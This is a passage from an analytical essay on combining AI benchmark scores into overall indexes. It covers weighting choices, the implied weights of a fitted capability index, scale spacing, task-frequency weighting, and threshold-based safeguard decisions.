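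About 100 independent cells would measure the coverage of 90% intervals to within 3 points. Measuring it separately for five groups, such as old models and new ones, would take 500. Comparing two methods' accuracy takes a similar number. If the difference between their errors varies from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 4 points, an average difference of half a point would reach two standard errors with about 256 cells. Cells from the same model or benchmark tend to have similar errors, so the sample should include many models and many benchmarks. This would be expensive, especially for agentic benchmarks, but leaving those out would remove the cases where differences between harnesses can be largest.

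If the source offsets improve predictions of the controlled runs but not of published scores, they have probably captured real bias. If they improve neither, the offsets may be small or irregular, or the table may have too few cells with several sources to estimate them. If the hand-set rule matches the GP in both accuracy and coverage, the GP would save people the work of choosing evidential weights but wouldn't give better estimates.

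## Combining predicted scores into one overall number

Suppose one of those methods worked perfectly, so that every cell in the score table had a correct posterior. Anyone who wanted a single number for each model would still have to decide how much each benchmark counts. If a model's true score on benchmark $b$ is $f_b$ and the benchmark's value weight is $w_b$, the overall score $S$ and its posterior mean and variance are

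$$S=\sum_b w_b f_b,\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\mu},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(S)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}V\mathbf{w}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the vector of posterior means and $V$ is the matrix of posterior covariances. A Gaussian process (GP) provides both, but someone has to choose the weights $\mathbf{w}$.

The covariances in $V$ affect the width of the interval. If two benchmarks count equally and each has a posterior standard deviation of 4 points, the overall score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points when the errors are independent and 3.5 when their correlation is 0.5.

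Using the uncertainties to choose the $\mathbf{w}$ that minimizes the variance of $S$ would make sense if all the scores measured the same quantity, as two kitchen scales do when they weigh the same flour. But coding and science are different abilities. If the posterior standard deviation is 2 points for coding and 6 for science, with independent errors, the variance is smallest with 90% of the weight on coding, so the overall score would be mostly a coding score only because coding is easier to measure.

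### Two models that each lead on one skill

Model X scores 70 on coding and 50 on science, and model Y scores 58 and 60. Assume that these scores have no error at all. If coding has weight $w$ and science has the rest, then

$$S_X=50+20w,\qquad S_Y=60-2w.$$

X leads if $22w>10$, meaning coding gets more than about 45% of the weight. Otherwise Y leads. More testing can't settle which model is better overall, because there is nothing left to learn about either one.

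Now suppose that the gap between the two models has an independent error of 4 points on each skill.

| Weight of coding | Score of X | Score of Y | Probability that X leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.0 | 59.4 | 13% |
| 50% | 60.0 | 59.0 | 64% |
| 70% | 64.0 | 58.6 | 96% |

All three probabilities can be perfectly calibrated. As testing reduces the error, the first falls towards 0% and the other two rise towards 100%.

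Someone unsure about the weight could put a probability distribution on it. The expected overall score then depends only on the average weight. A uniform distribution from 0% to 100% has an average of 50%, so X has the higher expected score, just as it would with a fixed weight of 50%.

### How one index sets its weights

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand and publishes them. It changed them three times between January and October 2026. In January, version 4.0 had four equally weighted categories, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It changed the weights again in September and returned to equal category weights in October. The table gives the weights, with the June benchmarks grouped into the September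 categories.

| Version | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The categories also changed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, counted as science in Artificial Analysis's version 4.3, but the exam's successor counts as general in version 5.

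When Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private test sets to 40% in September, it gave one reason about evidence and one about value. It wanted to prevent gaming and to measure real-world use. Gaming is a problem of evidence, because a high score on leaked questions is weak evidence of skill. A statistical model could account for this by assuming more noise in public test scores. How much real-world office work should count compared with physics is a question of value, which estimating noise can't answer.

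Changing the tests can matter more than changing the weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 12-point gap between the leading model and the best open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in version 5, compared with 3 points in version 4.3. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters were still awaiting release, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. But it scored 34% on a new set of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. How far open models trail the leader therefore depends partly on how much those research tasks matter to the person asking.

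### Letting a fitted index set the weights

A capability index like that of Ho and colleagues has no hand-set benchmark weights, but its fit implies some. To find them, hold the difficulties and slopes fixed and ignore the small penalty on large values. Each score $y_b$ then implies a capability of its own, $c_b$, the point at which the benchmark's S-curve predicts exactly that score. Near the fitted capability $C$, the curve is almost a straight line with gradient

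$$g_b=\alpha_b\,p_b(1-p_b),$$

where $\alpha_b$ is the slope and $p_b$ the expected score. The gap between the observed and the expected score is therefore roughly $g_b(c_b-C)$. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared gaps, which gives

$$\hat C\approx\frac{\sum_b g_b^2\,c_b}{\sum_b g_b^2}.$$

The fitted capability is a weighted average of the capabilities that the individual benchmarks imply, with weights proportional to $[\alpha_b\,p_b(1-p_b)]^2$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope and $p_b$ is the model's expected score on it. At equal slopes, a benchmark on which the model scores 50% gets about 28 times the weight of one on which it scores 95%, because $(0.25/0.0475)^2=27.7$. Doubling a benchmark's slope while its expected score stays the same quadruples its weight.

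The ratio of 28 applies to the capabilities that the two benchmarks imply. One extra point of score moves the estimate in proportion to $g_b$, so a point on the first benchmark moves it only 5.3 times as much as a point on the second. Epoch's current index also assumes less noise near the ends of the scale than in the middle, which reduces the ratio from 28 to roughly 4 or 5 at typical noise levels.

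These weights differ from model to model. Suppose a coding benchmark and a harder science benchmark have equal slopes. A weak model scores 50% on coding and 5% on science, and a strong one scores 95% and 50%. Under least squares, coding gets about 97% of the weight for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. The index puts both models on one scale, even though it rates the weak model mainly on coding and the strong one mainly on science. This is reasonable if one ability underlies both skills, but misleading if the skills can develop separately.

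The implied weights measure how informative a benchmark is about the common factor, which can differ greatly from its importance. If a model scores 2% on a test of a hazardous skill, that test gets about 1/160 of the weight of a test on which the model scores 50%, however much a government cares about the hazard. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable within their domain.

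The weights also depend on which benchmarks the table includes. As with a plain average, adding a near-copy of the science benchmark gives science more weight, which could put Y ahead of X. The analyst's choice of benchmarks therefore has the same effect as setting weights by hand.

There is still a good case that a fitted index is less arbitrary than hand-set weights. Anyone can rerun the fit, and nobody can adjust a weight to favour a particular model without changing the data or the method. The common factor also predicts results outside the index. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with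 only about ten models.

I would trust a fitted index over committee-chosen weights to predict how a model will do on another broad test. That advantage doesn't carry over to choosing a model for a particular job. Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to the benchmarks they find more reliable or more relevant to their purposes.

### Whether capability has a meaningful scale

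A second dispute is over what a ten-point difference means. Epoch AI treats absolute values on its index as meaningless but describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, the index can show whether progress is speeding up.

The objection is that the equal steps come from the assumed S-curve, not the data. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. With the straight line, going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, while with the S-curve it takes twice as much. Both versions fit the scores about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing is right.

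Time horizons show how much the spacing can matter. Ho and colleagues fitted a mapping in which the time horizon is proportional to $e^{3.69\,C}$, where $C$ is a model's estimated capability. They estimate $C$ at 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

| Scale | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Predicted time horizon (GPT-4 = 1) | 5.1 | 42 | 8.2 |

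The two steps are nearly equal on the first scale, but on the second the later step is about eight times as large as the earlier one. Both scales put the models in the same order, and with suitably adjusted curves both predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The same evidence could therefore be described as steady progress or as explosive progress.

New benchmarks add to the problem because their designers want to separate the current models, so the tests change as the models do. If many new benchmarks reward step-by-step reasoning just as reasoning models are released, the common factor shifts towards reasoning, and progress on the index can look faster than it would have on the older mix of skills.

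The sceptics seem right to me about distances, at least until someone ties the scale to an outside quantity such as hours of work or money. Rankings are safer, because if one model beats another on every benchmark, any scale that rises with the scores will rank it higher. But when models have different strengths, their ranking still depends on the weights, and stretching the scale doesn't change that.

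### Weighting by how often tasks occur

Another way to avoid choosing benchmark weights is to weight each type of task by its share of the tasks people want done. If a share $\pi_t$ of the tasks is of type $t$, and a model succeeds at that type with probability $f_t$, its expected success rate is $\sum_t \pi_t f_t$.

Artificial Analysis does this for several professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in a field's real-world tasks, using a list of work activities like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The table compares three of these indexes with the general one.

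| What the tests measure | General index | Legal | Strategy and operations | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long office projects | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% | 35% | – |
| Recall of knowledge | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Not making things up | 5% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Difficult exam questions | 10% | 15% | – | 20% |
| Long documents | 5% | 10% | 5% | – |
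| Coding | 25% | – | – | 15% |
| Science | 25% | – | – | 20% |

A law firm would have little use for the general index, since half of it comes from coding and science, which have no weight in the legal index. Task shares are also easier to debate than abstract importance, because an employer can record what its staff do.

But the employer still has to decide whether to weight tasks by their number, the hours they take or the losses a mistake could cause. Each choice gives a different set of weights from the same records. Suppose a lawyer writes 90 emails a week, at two minutes each, and reviews one contract, which takes three hours. Emails make up 99% of the tasks but 50% of the working time. If a mistake in the contract could cost the client millions, and a clumsy email costs nothing, the contract should probably get most of the weight.

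Someone also has to match each task to a benchmark. Artificial Analysis uses the difficult exam questions to represent legal reasoning, such as interpreting statutes. If someone graded several models on real legal work, a GP could help test whether the exam questions predict performance on it.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its categories from a theory of human cognition rather than from a profession. It divides general intelligence into ten domains and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. It also reports that current models have critical deficits in some domains, especially in storing long-term memories. If the ten domains count equally, a model with no long-term memory could still score 90%. The theory describes how human abilities are organised, but it doesn't determine how much lacking one should lower the total.

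### Profiles and ranges of weights

A publisher can also leave the weights to the reader by showing a score for each category. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs shows these scores next to Artificial Analysis's totals. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A company that wants help with office work would draw the opposite conclusion from these scores to one that wants help with research, and the total isn't a good guide for either company. Applying the September category weights to these four scores would raise the total to about 28.

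Profiles still contain weights at a lower level. For example, Raschka's coding score is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench because it keeps Artificial Analysis's proportions. Readers who look at several profiles also tend to need a way to compare them.

One way is to report the range of weights under which each model leads. If the scores had no error, X would lead when coding counts for more than 45% of the total, and Y would lead when it counts for less. With the 4-point errors from the earlier table, X leads with at least 90% probability if coding counts for more than about 62%, and Y does if it counts for less than about 27%. Between those two values, the evidence is too weak to choose confidently. More testing would narrow this range towards 45%, but a reader whose weight is far outside it needn't wait.

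Ranges of weights can also show that a model never ranks first. For example, a model that scores 63 on coding and 54 on science beats X on science and Y on coding, so neither beats it on both. But X scores higher overall when coding's weight is above 36%, and Y scores higher overall when that weight is below 55%, so at least one of them is ahead at every weight.

With many benchmarks, a full map of the weights is hard to draw, but an analyst can vary one category at a time. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, though Astra leads on both science tests. Combining those tests in the index's proportions gives Astra about 66.6 on science and Opus 59.8, if we use Astra's high-effort result on the physics test. Science counts for 25% of the index, so Opus must lead by about 3.6 points on average in the other three categories. If those three keep their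 relative weights, Astra moves ahead once science counts for more than about 35%. Because the published totals are whole numbers, the true boundary could be anywhere from 25% to 42%, a range that is more informative than the one-point lead.

The score leaves out some considerations, such as cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 on the same index, three points below Opus 5.5, but Artificial Analysis puts its cost at $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. Whether the extra three points are worth about eight times the price depends on the job.

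### Decisions that need no overall number

A weighted sum assumes that every extra point on a benchmark is worth the same and that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. Neither assumption suits a safety decision about a single hazardous skill.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true score on a test of dangerous laboratory skills is above 60%. The first model has an overall score of 65 and a posterior of 45 ± 4 on that test. The second has an overall score of 50 and a posterior of 52 ± 6. If the posteriors are Gaussian, the probability of exceeding the threshold is about 1 in 10,000 for the first model and 9% for the second. The second model is more likely to need the safeguards, although its overall score is lower. These probabilities don't depend on how much weight the overall score gives to coding compared with science.

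The developer still has to make value judgments about the threshold and how much risk to accept. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards to a safe one, the developer should add them whenever $20p>1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model is above the threshold. This holds for any $p$ above about 4.8%, so the second model needs safeguards.

Calibrated uncertainty matters more here than it did for X and Y without error. If the GP had predicted 52 ± 4 for the second model, the probability of a score above 60% would have been 2.3%, and the developer would have left the safeguards out. This decision needs a posterior that is accurate for this test and this model, including in the tail above 60%, and good average coverage doesn't guarantee that.

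Some hazards require two skills at once, such as planning an attack and carrying out the laboratory work. If a model has a 30% chance of passing the threshold on each, its chance of passing both is 9% if the two outcomes are independent and 30% if they always occur together. The posterior covariances determine where the chance falls between those figures. Adding the two scores would be a mistake, because a model that plans very well but fails in the laboratory could get the same total as one that is good enough at both.
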